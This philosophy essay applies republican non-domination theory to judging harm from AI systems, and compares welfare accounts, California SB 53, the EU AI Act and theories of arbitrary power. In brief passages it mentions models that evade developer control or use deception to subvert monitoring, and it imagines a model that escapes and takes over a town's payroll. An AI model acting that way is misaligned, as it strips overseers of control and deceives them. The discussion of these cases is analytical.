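# Non-domination as a standard for judging harm from AI systems

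## Two ways of judging harm

In political philosophy, a person has non-domination when nobody else has the power to interfere with them at will. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, equates non-domination with freedom itself, and argues that a person subject to another's will lacks it even when the other is benevolent. This view is called republicanism, after the Roman republic, and is unrelated to any political party. Its classic examples of dominated people are slaves, wives under patriarchal law and the subjects of tyrants. Some writers have recently extended the idea to artificial intelligence. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies it to the algorithms behind advertising and social media, while *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies it to a possible future AI whose abilities far exceed those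 of its overseers.

On the more familiar view, the harm an AI system does depends on how much worse it makes people's lives. This view and the non-domination standard agree about many cases, since people under another's power often suffer for it. They differ about cases where people are under another's power but don't suffer, and about disasters that don't put anyone under another's power.

### Harm as a loss of well-being

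Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, who breaks her wrist. The usual philosophical way to decide whether the collision harmed her is to compare her life as it went with the life she would have led without the collision. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this counterfactual comparative account both in words and formally. An event harms someone overall just when it leaves their life, taken as a whole, worse than it would have been had the event not happened. The size of the harm follows naturally:

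harm of *e* to *S* = *W*(nearest world without *e*) − *W*(actual world)

Here *W* is the welfare of the person *S*, and the nearest world is the course of events that differs from the real one only as much as the absence of *e* requires. If the result is positive, *e* harmed *S*.

An event can harm someone in one respect, which is called a pro tanto harm, without harming them overall. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and receives a bonus that leaves her better off on balance. The twisted ankle is still a pro tanto harm. Much technology is similar, in that a system may leave its users better off overall and still harm them in a particular way.

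The account is appealing partly because it explains why death is bad for the person who dies. The dead have no bad experiences, but they miss the good ones they would have had. The account also has well-known problems. If a neighbour considers giving you a bicycle and decides against it, you are worse off than if he had given it to you, but he has hardly harmed you. And if one thug breaks your leg a moment before a second would have done the same, you would have been no better off without the first, so the simple account implies that he did you no harm. An AI company that defends a dangerous release by saying that a competitor was about to release the same thing is in effect making the first thug's excuse. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the LSE, sees a deeper problem in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither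 true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

These are disputes about what to compare a life with. They leave alone the assumption that harm is a matter of well-being, and for that one needs a theory of what well-being is. Philosophers usually distinguish three:

1. Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering.
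2. Preference theories: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if well informed.
3. Objective list theories: some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

According to hedonism, a man who spends contented evenings with an AI companion and wrongly believes that it loves him is doing well. He is doing less well on a preference theory if he wanted to be loved, and may be doing worse still on an objective list theory that includes real friendship. Many philosophers see it as a merit of the comparative account that it does not require a choice among these theories, since any of them can supply the *W*. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is an illusion because our judgements about harm already draw on unspoken views about well-being.

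Under the welfare test, a harm is as serious as the loss of welfare it causes or can be expected to cause. The choice of a theory of welfare also affects how far this test differs from the republican one. A theorist who put independence from other people's wills on the objective list would count domination as a loss of welfare by definition. On the other two theories, domination lowers welfare only if it causes suffering or frustrates a preference.

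### What present rules count

Lawmakers have acted without a settled theory of welfare, and have mostly not needed one, because death, injury and financial ruin are bad under any of the three theories and are comparatively easy to count.

California's Senate Bill 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, is a clear example. The state enacted it in September 2025 to govern "frontier models", roughly the AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or its use, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or else to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

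1. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It engages, with no meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 people. Legislators later halved the number but still measured the threshold in people.

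Evading control concerns who is in charge, but the statute counts it only as a possible cause of the fifty casualties or the billion dollars in losses. The rules on which incidents developers must report to the state, normally within 15 days, also tie loss of control to other harms. Loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring is reportable even when nobody gets hurt, but only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is defined by the same thresholds. The definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control and quietly took over the payroll of a mid-sized town, if no deaths or large losses were in prospect.

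European law relies less on numerical thresholds. *Article 5* of the EU AI Act lists the practices that the Union bans outright. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and point (b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where the distortion "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm". According to *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, such harms include "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, regulators should weigh severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not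 qualify as significant harm, but small harms that build up over time can, whereas the Californian definition requires a single incident.

The guidelines say these two bans protect "individual autonomy and well-being", but impairing autonomy is not enough to trigger the ban under point (a). The techniques must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the impairment must lead to significant harm. An AI system could therefore manipulate people into choices they would never otherwise have made and escape the ban, as long as those choices did them no significant harm. The Commission accepts this and says that in many cases manipulative systems will probably not reach the threshold.

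Not all of Article 5 works this way. Point (d) forbids using only a profile of someone or an assessment of their personality to predict that they will commit a crime, and requires no proof that the prediction hurt anyone. The newest ban concerns AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Such a system is unlawful if it does this without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". This holds even if the person has lost no money, suffered no distress and doesn't know the image exists. The clause also covers the sale of such systems, so it restricts people's power to make these images as well as the act of making them. This is quite different from the welfare test, and a republican would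 welcome it, although consent to a particular image is narrower than security against another person's power.

### The free person and the slave

The other tradition starts from Roman slavery. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains the Roman terms. A *servus*, or slave, depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master, and the Romans called that relationship *dominatio*. A *liber*, or free person, could choose as they wished within a standard range of choices, and the law protected that freedom regardless of what anyone else wanted. A slave with an easy-going master had a more comfortable life than a slave with a harsh one, but was no more free. Cicero added that liberty had to be equal throughout to be liberty.

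How faithfully modern republicans follow the Romans is open to dispute. Pinell (2025), in *Might Makes Right*, argues that Pettit's theory leaves out necessary parts of Cicero's account of liberty. If that is right, it weakens Pettit's claim to Roman ancestry, but the claim that domination is an evil needs its own justification either way.

Pettit finds the idea after Rome in the Italian city republics, among Dutch and English republicans, and in the American and French revolutions. Hamilton adds that early feminists such as Mary Astell and Mary Wollstonecraft used it to argue against men's power over women. The idea later lost influence to a rival conception of liberty, which Isaiah Berlin made famous in the twentieth century.

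In his essay "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, is the common liberal view. It means being able to "act unobstructed by others", and a person loses it to the degree that other people prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. Positive liberty is self-mastery, which on many versions means bringing one's lower impulses under rational control. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a woman living under a regime in which she may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. Nobody obstructs her, so her negative liberty to vote is intact, and she may also have self-mastery. Still, her vote depends on her husband's approval, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with that using either of Berlin's concepts.

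James Hickson's *The Republican Moment*, on the Blog of the APA, traces the recovery of the older idea to the historians J. G. A. Pocock and Quentin Skinner. From the mid-1970s, they reconstructed a line of thought running from ancient Rome through Renaissance Italy to the English Civil War and the American Revolution. Skinner argued against Berlin that earlier writers had a third conception of liberty, on which living at another's mercy is already a loss of liberty, whether or not the other ever interferes. Pettit developed this conception into a systematic theory in *Republicanism* (1997), which uses freedom as non-domination as a standard for judging laws and institutions.

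The standard also differs from Berlin's on whether laws reduce freedom. If freedom is non-interference, every law that restrains people takes some freedom from them, even when the law is worth having. Republicans hold that interference need not make anyone less free if it comes from a government that the public can check and that has to track the interests of the people subject to it. A republican can therefore support strict rules for AI companies without conceding that each rule sacrifices liberty for safety.

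Governments can also dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) records the traditional distinction between *dominium*, domination by private parties, and *imperium*, domination by the state. Pettit similarly distinguishes horizontal domination, by other citizens, from vertical domination, by the government. An employer who can use software to dismiss workers at whim is an example of *dominium*, and a police force that can search anyone's messages without a warrant is an example of *imperium*. A state strong enough to protect people from private domination is also strong enough to dominate them. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". For a republican, lawful activity can still be domination, because a badly designed law can give officials unchecked power.

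### Three strengths of the claim

If "harm" means only a loss of welfare, then domination without such a loss is at most a wrong. Rubel and colleagues use the words this way and treat the main complaints about algorithms as complaints about wrongs. The label matters little compared with how much weight domination should carry when people decide which AI systems to forbid, restrict or worry about. There are three answers to that question, which differ in strength.

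The replacement claim, the boldest, holds that a harm is serious when, and because, it leaves people dominated, so the non-domination test entirely replaces the welfare test. Deaths and lost savings would affect how serious an AI incident is only through their connection to someone's power over someone else. One clear case of an AI system causing grave harm without leaving anyone dominated would refute the claim.

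The priority claim is that both tests count but domination outranks loss of welfare. On a strict reading, no gain in welfare could justify leaving people dominated; on a looser reading, only a very large gain could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to the republican revival, which treats domination as "the primary political evil". That view is about politics, however, and extending it to every sort of harm a machine might do requires a further argument. The priority claim is hard to apply when people would live much better under an AI system's power than outside it.

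The addition claim, the most modest of the three, is that domination is bad in itself and should be weighed alongside welfare, where either may outweigh the other. Rubel and colleagues come close to this view when they call shortfalls of freedom, including domination, prima facie bad but open to being outweighed, for instance by the needs of public health. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that domination is not bad at all when it brings no actual or expected loss of welfare. That would also refute the other two claims, because both presuppose that domination is bad in itself. But a republican could give up replacement, and then priority, and still object to the model that took over the town's payroll.

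## What it is to be dominated

A slave is plainly dominated, but it is usually harder to tell whether someone who deals with an AI system is, so we need a definition. Pettit gives one in *Domination and Subordination* (September 2026). He starts with what it takes to dominate somebody in a single choice, then builds on that to explain the domination of a person.

### From a choice to a person

A choice in Pettit's sense is a set of options that exclude one another, cover everything the person could do, and are up to her. Before an election, a worker might have the options of speaking for the government, speaking against it, or keeping quiet. Minor variations do not add options, so sending a newspaper a letter and sending it an email are the same option unless she or her society cares about the difference.

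Another party interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. They can remove an option by force, or just by controlling an agenda so that the option never comes up. Replacing an option usually means attaching a burden to it. If speaking against the government will get the worker fired, her option of simply speaking has been replaced with speaking and losing her job. Misrepresentation covers both lying to her about her options and manipulating how she perceives or understands them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who runs over your bicycle removes the option of riding it, someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and someone who persuades you that only idiots cycle misrepresents it.

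In his 2024 essay, Pettit holds that a reward you can refuse only adds an option, but a benefit you cannot refuse reduces your freedom just as a penalty would, even if you welcome it. By that reasoning, a software upgrade that users cannot decline interferes with them even if they all like it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference, while Philippe Van Parijs also counts hindrances that nobody imposes knowingly. On Carter and Kramer's view, software that manipulates people without removing any option does not interfere in their choices. That would leave much of what people fear from AI outside the theory, so Pettit's broader list is more useful here.

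The option at risk does not have to be the one the person wants. Berlin pointed out that if it did, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. He pictured a free choice as a set of open doors, including doors nobody intends to use. Pettit accepts this picture and adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at their discretion. Anyone who walks through a door then does so with the doorkeeper's permission, even if the doorkeeper never shuts one.

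The central claim is therefore that another agent dominates your choice if they have the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets her speak as she wishes. She speaks and keeps her job without interference, but he could have stopped her if he had changed his mind. Pettit says that she has latitude but not liberty.

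The employer must be aware of having the power, because someone who does not realise that they could interfere cannot yet do so at will. The worker need not be aware of it. If she learns only after leaving the firm that her contract allowed dismissal for political speech, she was still dominated while she worked there. Domination differs in this way from subordination, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny proposes as a better account of what is wrong with bondage and caste. Subordination in his sense exists only where people register it in thought or feeling. A boss can therefore end subordination by refusing to use or endorse his superior power, and an underling can end it by refusing to submit, but neither change of attitude ends domination.

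Domination also requires that somebody already has such a power. Pettit distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent will turn up. An employer who can dismiss a worker today dominates her, however unlikely the dismissal is. A ruthless investor who may buy the firm next year does not dominate her yet, and she has reason to worry about him only to the extent that the purchase is probable.

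Plenty of people have some trivial power over us, and Pettit does not think that every dominated choice makes a dominated person. The choices that count are the basic liberties, which matter for living well in a given society. His examples include managing your own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and making contracts. They must also be choices that everybody can make at once. This rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road you like, or to address an assembled audience whenever you like, since the opportunity to speak would be worthless if everyone took it. The rules of the road and the rules of debate turn these into choices that everyone can exercise and enjoy together. The list of basic liberties changes with culture and technology. A free Roman needed different liberties from a free person today, and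 a society that moves its banking, job applications and medical appointments online will presumably have to add secure access to an account to the list.

For Pettit, a free person has adequate protection in the basic liberties, equal to everyone else's. Being a free person is a status rather than a count of undominated choices, so two citizens can be equally free persons even if one is much richer and has far more options. The protection only has to be good enough for people to pass his eyeball test, meaning that they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

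Put together, A dominates B when:

1. B has a choice among options that B would be capable of taking if nobody intervened.
2. A, who is another individual or an organised group, can remove, replace or misrepresent one of those options, or credibly threaten to.
3. A is aware of having this power.
4. A can use it at will, or nearly so, because nothing suitable checks it.
5. The choice is one of the basic liberties.
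6. B's protection against A falls short of what people need to deal with one another as equals.

Conditions 1 to 4 describe a dominated choice, and a person is dominated when conditions 5 and 6 also hold. A can dominate B without using the power or meaning any harm, even if B doesn't know of the power and is no worse off. If the courts enforced a law against dismissal for political speech, condition 4 would no longer hold and the worker would be free in that respect, even if her employer had never thought of dismissing her.

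### Three accounts of arbitrary power

The traditional name for the power in condition 4 is arbitrary power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* warns against taking the word to mean "random", since a slave who learns to predict his master's behaviour is no freer for it. "Discretionary" is closer but still wrong, because Congress can give the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wide discretion, and this need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank answers for using it towards known ends and by permitted means. Pettit adds that the word describes the power and not the act. An employer with an unchecked power to dismiss people has arbitrary power even when he uses it for an excellent reason. Republicans disagree about what sort of check would make power non-arbitrary.

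In Pettit's early account, restated in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit 2006), interference is non-arbitrary when something forces the interferer to track the interests that the other person is ready to avow. These are the interests people would in fact declare, not those a wise observer thinks they should have. The interferer must be forced because an official who merely happens to do what people want may stop tomorrow. Pettit compares the interferer to the sailors who keep Ulysses bound to the mast, as he has ordered. A private party must track the interests of the particular person it interferes with, while a government must track the interests that citizens have in common, so a tax can be non-arbitrary even though a given taxpayer would rather not pay it.

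In later work Pettit speaks of uncontrolled power instead. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains that on this account someone who has the power to interfere with you does not dominate you if they can use it only on terms you impose. Suppose you are trying to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your alcohol cabinet and tell him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If he refuses to hand it over tonight, he interferes with you, but under your control. If he kept it because you had annoyed him, or because he had decided for himself that you drink too much, he would dominate you. No citizen can control a whole state like this without dominating everyone else, so each must have an equal share in controlling it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit contrasts this idea with theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or its merits, and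 argues that only control protects individuals from domination.

The political theorist Frank Lovett rejects both formulas. In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), he argues for a procedural account, on which power is non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. He imagines a society in which one group rules the others for its own benefit. The weaker groups cannot hope to displace the rulers, so they ask only that the rulers' privileges be written down and enforced by independent judges. The rulers agree, since the rules will favour them anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, even though the weaker groups have gained no say in anything.

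An invented case shows how the three accounts differ. A government agency uses software to decide who receives a housing allowance. The rules are on a public website in plain language, and one of them stops the allowance for six weeks if a claimant misses two appointments in ninety days, whatever the reason. The software treats everybody alike, no official can override it, and an independent tribunal corrects any decision that departs from the published text. The agency can change the rules only by a fixed procedure and with three months' notice. But the agency consulted neither claimants nor anyone else about the rules, no elected body approved them, and the tribunal will not hear complaints about the rules themselves. Denise, a claimant, misses two appointments in ninety days because she is in hospital, and she loses her allowance for six weeks.

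If we treat the agency as the holder of the power for now, it arguably interferes with Denise, even though it only stops giving her something. The rule penalizes going into hospital, and Pettit counts access to material resources among the basic liberties and expects the state to provide for people who lack them. He also notes that welfare laws protect the needy from having to accept contracts under which others would dominate them.

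On Lovett's account, the agency does not dominate Denise, because rules that she can read and that the tribunal enforces determine what happens to her. The rules may be cruel, but that is a separate objection from domination.

On the interests account, the agency does dominate Denise, because nothing forces it to track the interests she shares with other citizens. This would be true even if every rule happened to suit them. But if the country also had a constitutional court that struck down any benefit rule that ignored interests citizens generally avow, such as keeping one's home during an illness, the agency would no longer dominate her, even if claimants again had no part in the court's design or membership.

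On the control account it still would, because other people protect her interests on terms she has no share in setting. To meet this standard, claimants would need an equal share in choosing those who make the rules, and the means to contest the rules in court, in the press and through street protest. They would not need to win. In his latest paper Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose out should have good reason to think they were unlucky and that the decision did not depend on the hostility or indifference of those in charge.

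| Version of the benefits system | Interests account (early Pettit) | Control account (later Pettit) | Rules account (Lovett) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules bind the agency, and nothing else does | Dominated | Dominated | Not dominated |
| A court also forces the rules to track common interests | Not dominated | Dominated | Not dominated |
| Claimants also share equally in making and contesting the rules | Not dominated | Not dominated | Not dominated |
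| Officials can secretly override the software as they please | Dominated | Dominated | Dominated |

Pettit's list of the powers by which a state can dominate people explains much of the pattern. A state has corralling power if it can keep people within its borders against their will, discriminatory power if it can treat like cases differently, and discretionary power if it can impose whatever uniform laws it likes. The benefits software, with its tribunal, removes almost all of the agency's discriminatory power, and may do so better than human caseworkers would, but it doesn't reduce the agency's discretionary power. Lovett regards the agency's power as non-arbitrary once published rules bind it, while Pettit also wants the people who live under the rules to have control over them.

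The difference between the early and later Pettit is less clear-cut than the table suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" for clarity, without changing his view. In 2006 he was already saying that when power is forced to track the interests of the person affected, that person has a kind of control over it. In his 1997 book he also held that nobody can find out whether power is arbitrary without a public discussion in which people speak for themselves, so in practice a court that never heard from claimants would probably get their interests wrong. The two versions can still give different answers, as the second row shows, and some theorists think the earlier one, based on interests, was right. Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend it as his best.

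Each account has a weakness. The interests account depends on which interests people are ready to avow, and they may have learned to avow few. Pettit gives the example of a society whose shared religion puts wives under their husbands' power. If nobody there is ready to avow a common interest in changing this, the account gives the state no authority to act. The problem is worse where a powerful party can influence what people say they want, as the makers of persuasive software can.

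Hardly anyone literally controls a modern state, which is a problem for the control account. One can answer that a fair share of control is enough, but then the definition includes an idea of fairness and is no longer purely factual.

The problem with the rules account is that it implies some terrible regimes do not dominate anyone. In his earlier work, Lovett accepted that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and South African apartheid might no longer be systems of domination if they strictly followed explicit rules. He thought they would still be oppressive because of other political evils. Cotton makes a similar point about ordinary employment in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, arguing that a law can bind a boss and still be a bad law, so justice needs values besides non-domination. Anyone who adopts Lovett's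 account must therefore give up the replacement claim, since oppression under strict rules would be a serious harm without domination.

Lovett's intuition is still partly right. The philosopher Christopher McCammon asks us to imagine a rule that lets one person put another in the stocks but not whip them. The rule improves the victim's position, because the bully's own judgement no longer settles everything. But a group that writes the rules alone, consulting only its own sense of how things should be, is as isolated in its decisions as a lone bully, and the housing agency is such a group. The control account handles this case better, and it best explains why apartheid would still have been domination even if it had strictly followed the law. Lovett's condition is still a useful minimum, though it is harder for automated systems to meet than it may seem, because publishing the code of a model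 that nobody can interpret does not make its rules common knowledge.

### What it costs to leave

Denise also has nowhere else to go. Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) makes this part of the definition: people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. As Cotton explains these terms, two parties are in a social relationship if the best choice for one depends on what the other does or is likely to do. An employee deciding whether to ask for overtime has to consider how the boss will react, but a commuter buying a newspaper at a busy station does not have to consider the seller, because neither charm nor rudeness will change the price. The more a party thinks they would lose by leaving the relationship, the more they depend on it. An employee with a private fortune may have a tyrannical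 boss and not be dominated, because she can resign whenever she likes.

In his early work Lovett also required an imbalance of power, which gives a scheme of three quantities:

domination of *B* by *A* = *f*(*B*'s exit cost, *A*'s advantage in power over *B*, arbitrariness of *A*'s power)

Here *f* rises with each quantity and is zero if any of them is zero. The formula has no agreed units, but it shows that there is more than one way to reduce domination. A charity that offered Denise the same allowance on easier terms would lower her exit cost without changing the agency or its rules. A choice among several good chatbots protects a user in the same way, though less so once one of them has stored years of her work in a form she cannot take with her.

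Lovett used this reasoning to argue for an unconditional basic income, which would enable any worker to leave a dominating boss. Cotton objects that banning contracts that let employers dominate would work just as well, so the theory gives us no basis for choosing between the two policies. I do not think this is a flaw in the definition, because it can identify domination without determining which policy is the best remedy.

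Cotton's other objections to Lovett's scheme are more fundamental. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a worker can replace her job at once on the same terms, so her exit cost is zero and, on Lovett's scheme, no boss dominates her however badly bosses behave. Cotton also describes a factory that dumps waste on a poor farmer's land and will not stop for pleas, threats or any price the farmer could pay. On Cotton's reading, the factory does not dominate the farmer, because nothing he does affects what it does and so they have no social relationship. This is an odd result for a theory of powerlessness, since it excludes the farmer because he is completely powerless. Pettit's conditions avoid it, because the factory's owners can knowingly take away the farmer's options whenever they like.

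Pettit has no separate condition about exit, but the difficulty of leaving still matters on his view, because it affects how much a power-holder can do. An employer who fires someone with five other job offers imposes only a small penalty. Pamela Pansardi argues against Lovett that if A's power over B consists in controlling things B cannot get elsewhere, then the difficulty of leaving and the imbalance of power are not really separate conditions.

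Lovett has since dropped the imbalance condition, persuaded by Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place. Either could kill the other by drawing first, so Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other. MacRae defends the older view in *Does domination require unequal power?* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that each gunslinger depends on the other's arbitrary will, but argues that the evil in slavery, patriarchy and tyranny was always unequal status, and the gunslingers are equals. If he is right, two parties can be at each other's mercy without either dominating the other.

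### Why self-restraint is no check

Suppose officials can secretly override the benefits software, as in one version of the earlier example, but the agency's director has sincerely resolved never to use this power against anyone, and in ten years she never has. Republicans hold that she still dominates the claimants, and that her resolve does not even reduce the domination.

In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit argues that people who believe interfering would be wrong may still do it, from weakness of will or malice. Domination can therefore be contained only by external checks that "remove or replace the interference option or put it cognitively off ...". Simpson points out that if a power-holder's own restraint were enough to prevent domination, the slave of a kindly master would be free, and republicans would lose their main example.

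Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) states the general principle that protection must hold however the power-holder's preferences vary, including whether they are benevolent. The paper still takes probability into account. Since no protection is perfect, the aim is to make interference as unlikely as possible when the power-holder wants to interfere. The director's good character makes it unlikely that she will want to, whereas an audit log that she cannot alter, read by an inspector who can remove her, makes it unlikely that she would succeed or escape the consequences if she did want to.

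According to Simpson, Pettit makes one narrow exception for a check inside the power-holder that disables them, as a phobia does. A guard with a paralysing fear of dogs cannot set them on a prisoner, even if he comes to want to, whereas a guard who thinks it wrong can do so as soon as he changes his mind. Pettit distinguishes being unable to interfere from being unwilling to. So a technical limit does not count as a check merely because engineers built it in. If the director can switch off the lock on the override with a single command, the lock restrains her only as long as she chooses to leave it on.

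Simpson thinks that if freedom requires external checks, too many people count as dominated. He describes a Dalit, a member of the group that upper castes treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. Within living memory, villagers lynched people like him for this. Now everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, and he draws water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions keep them from attacking him together. Those convictions are an internal check, which leaves the villagers able to attack, so by Pettit's standard he is still dominated. Simpson finds this unbelievable and concludes that freedom has to rest partly on the virtue of other people.

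Pettit's reply distinguishes an agent who has a power from an agent who might come to exist. Villagers who do not expect one another to join an attack are not a group that can attack at will, so they do not dominate the man at the well. Pettit also accepts that social norms, and the prospect of being shunned, can restrain powerful people where the law does not. These checks are external to each person even though they consist of other people's attitudes. This is a fair answer about a scattered crowd, but it doesn't apply to someone who holds the power alone and knows it, such as the director. The demand for external checks is much harder to resist for that kind of power.

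A republican can insist on external checks and still care about character. Melvin Rogers finds that black American republicans of the nineteenth century, such as Martin Delany and Maria W. Stewart, wanted white Americans to change their hearts as well as their laws. In his view, external checks are necessary but cannot by themselves repair a culture that denies some people's worth.

### Moral and non-moral definitions

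A definition of domination is moralised if one has to settle what is right or wrong before one can tell who dominates whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses plagiarism as an example of a wrong that can be defined without moralising, as presenting someone else's academic work as one's own. Pettit wants to define domination in the same way. For Pettit, "the facts of the matter" decide whether interference is arbitrary, and people with different values can agree that domination is present while disagreeing about how bad it is. A minister who thinks the housing rules are fair and a campaigner who thinks they are vicious could both accept that claimants have no control over the rules.

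On one moralised definition, A dominates B if A can wrong B with impunity. On others, domination is power that threatens people's basic or best interests, meaning what they have reason to value and not simply what they do value. These definitions are attractive partly because they do not class parents and carers as dominators merely for having great power over others, which is usually no injustice. They can also recognise domination that its victims have learned to approve of, which the interests account cannot easily do.

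But they make a poor independent test of harm. If domination is the power to wrong people, the minister and the campaigner will disagree about whether the agency dominates Denise for the same reasons they disagreed about the rules. And if wronging people means making their lives go worse, domination is the power to reduce someone's welfare with impunity, and the non-domination test becomes a version of the welfare test.

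A further danger is to assume that official permission makes interference non-arbitrary. Christopher McMahon, criticising Pettit, read him as holding that interference is arbitrary when it lacks a proper moral licence. Since people reasonably disagree about what deserves a licence, a government would have to decide by some acceptable procedure, and whatever it permitted would be non-arbitrary by definition. Nobody could then use the theory to criticise the outcome. Pettit replied that a good procedure permits interference because the interference is already non-arbitrary, and that the permission does not make it so. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. If a regulator's approval were enough to make a system non-dominating, claimants could never complain that the regulator had approved a system of domination.

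The non-moralised definition avoids these problems but counts more cases as domination. Pettit accepts that in a state of nature, with no law to restrain them, loving parents would dominate their children as much as cruel ones would. His definition also still depends partly on values. Conditions 1 to 4 can be matters of fact, but condition 5 refers to choices that are important for flourishing and condition 6 to adequate protection, and people with different values will disagree about what qualifies. Two auditors of the housing software should be able to agree on who can change its rules and who can stop them, but they may well disagree about whether a choice at stake is a basic liberty, which they cannot settle by inspecting the software.

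## How much power is too much

The most common objection to the republican account is that it counts too much power as domination. The driver behind you could run you off the road, the pharmacist could tamper with your pills, and any three people at the bus stop could beat you up. If all of them dominate you, then everybody is dominated all the time, and we learn nothing about how serious an AI system's harm is by calling the system dominating. The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls this the problem of "cheap domination". One of his examples, discussed in Lazar's *Micro-domination* (2021), is a neighbour who owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles. You stay on good terms with her to keep swimming, and you would be sorry to lose the arrangement, so on Lovett's definition she dominates you. McCammon thinks a definition with this result needs replacing.

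Pettit's conditions easily rule out domination in the pool case, because using someone else's pool is not a basic liberty. It is harder to rule out domination by the driver, the pharmacist and the people at the bus stop, who could take away choices that matter to anyone.

### Giants, carers and crowds

Some versions of the objection concern one powerful individual. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could do as he liked with everyone around him but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. According to Simpson's summary, Kramer accepts that this gentle giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them less free. A republican can reply that if the giant asked for a sheep, the neighbours would be wise to hand one over. They seem perfectly free only because, in the example, he is certain never to ask. Simpson adds that republican freedom is still possible wherever there are no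 giants, or where the state is strong enough to protect people from them.

Carers are a harder case, since no society could do without them. A woman who cannot eat, wash or turn over in bed without help is at her carer's mercy many times a day, and no inspector can be in the room each time. If this is domination, then an evil is inherent in one of the best things people do for each other. According to Simpson, the feminist philosophers Eva Feder Kittay and Marilyn Friedman have already revised the concept so that a person's own good character can count as a sufficient check. But republicans can do a good deal to protect the woman before they give up the demand for external checks. She will still need as much help, but her carer will be much less free to abuse that need if she controls the budget that pays the carer, can change carers at short notice, and regularly sees other people who would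 notice a bruise. Some unchecked power will remain, and whether it is too much depends on where one sets the threshold.

The crowd at the bus stop is an example of what Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, calls the coalition problem. Whatever you want to do, some set of other people could stop you if they acted together. Christian List and Pettit answered that a group can dominate only if it is organised as an agent, with shared beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class of students who could together drive their professor from the room, but who have no common plan to do so and are just a collection of individuals.

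Simpson argues that republicans cannot consistently give this answer, because they also say that citizens keep the government in check by being ready to resist it. These citizens are not organised as an agent either. They are what he calls a team, people who can act jointly when the occasion arises. If an unformed team has the power to bring down a government, Simpson sees no way to deny that unformed teams also have power over individuals.

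He supports this with a story about a slave and three masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave. In one version, one master is ready to attack, but the other two are kind and refuse to join in. Either kind master could doom the slave by changing her mind, so he depends on their goodwill. In the other version, all three are kind, so two would have to turn against him instead of one. He would still be wise to stay in their favor, and Pettit himself treats the need to ingratiate oneself as a sign of unfreedom.

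Simpson tests for this by supposing that some people who could coordinate each decide to join in interfering with you, while everyone else's will stays fixed. If they would succeed, they already have the power to interfere, and on the republican view they dominate you. By this test, nearly everyone who lives among other people is dominated, including a president, since his guards could combine against him.

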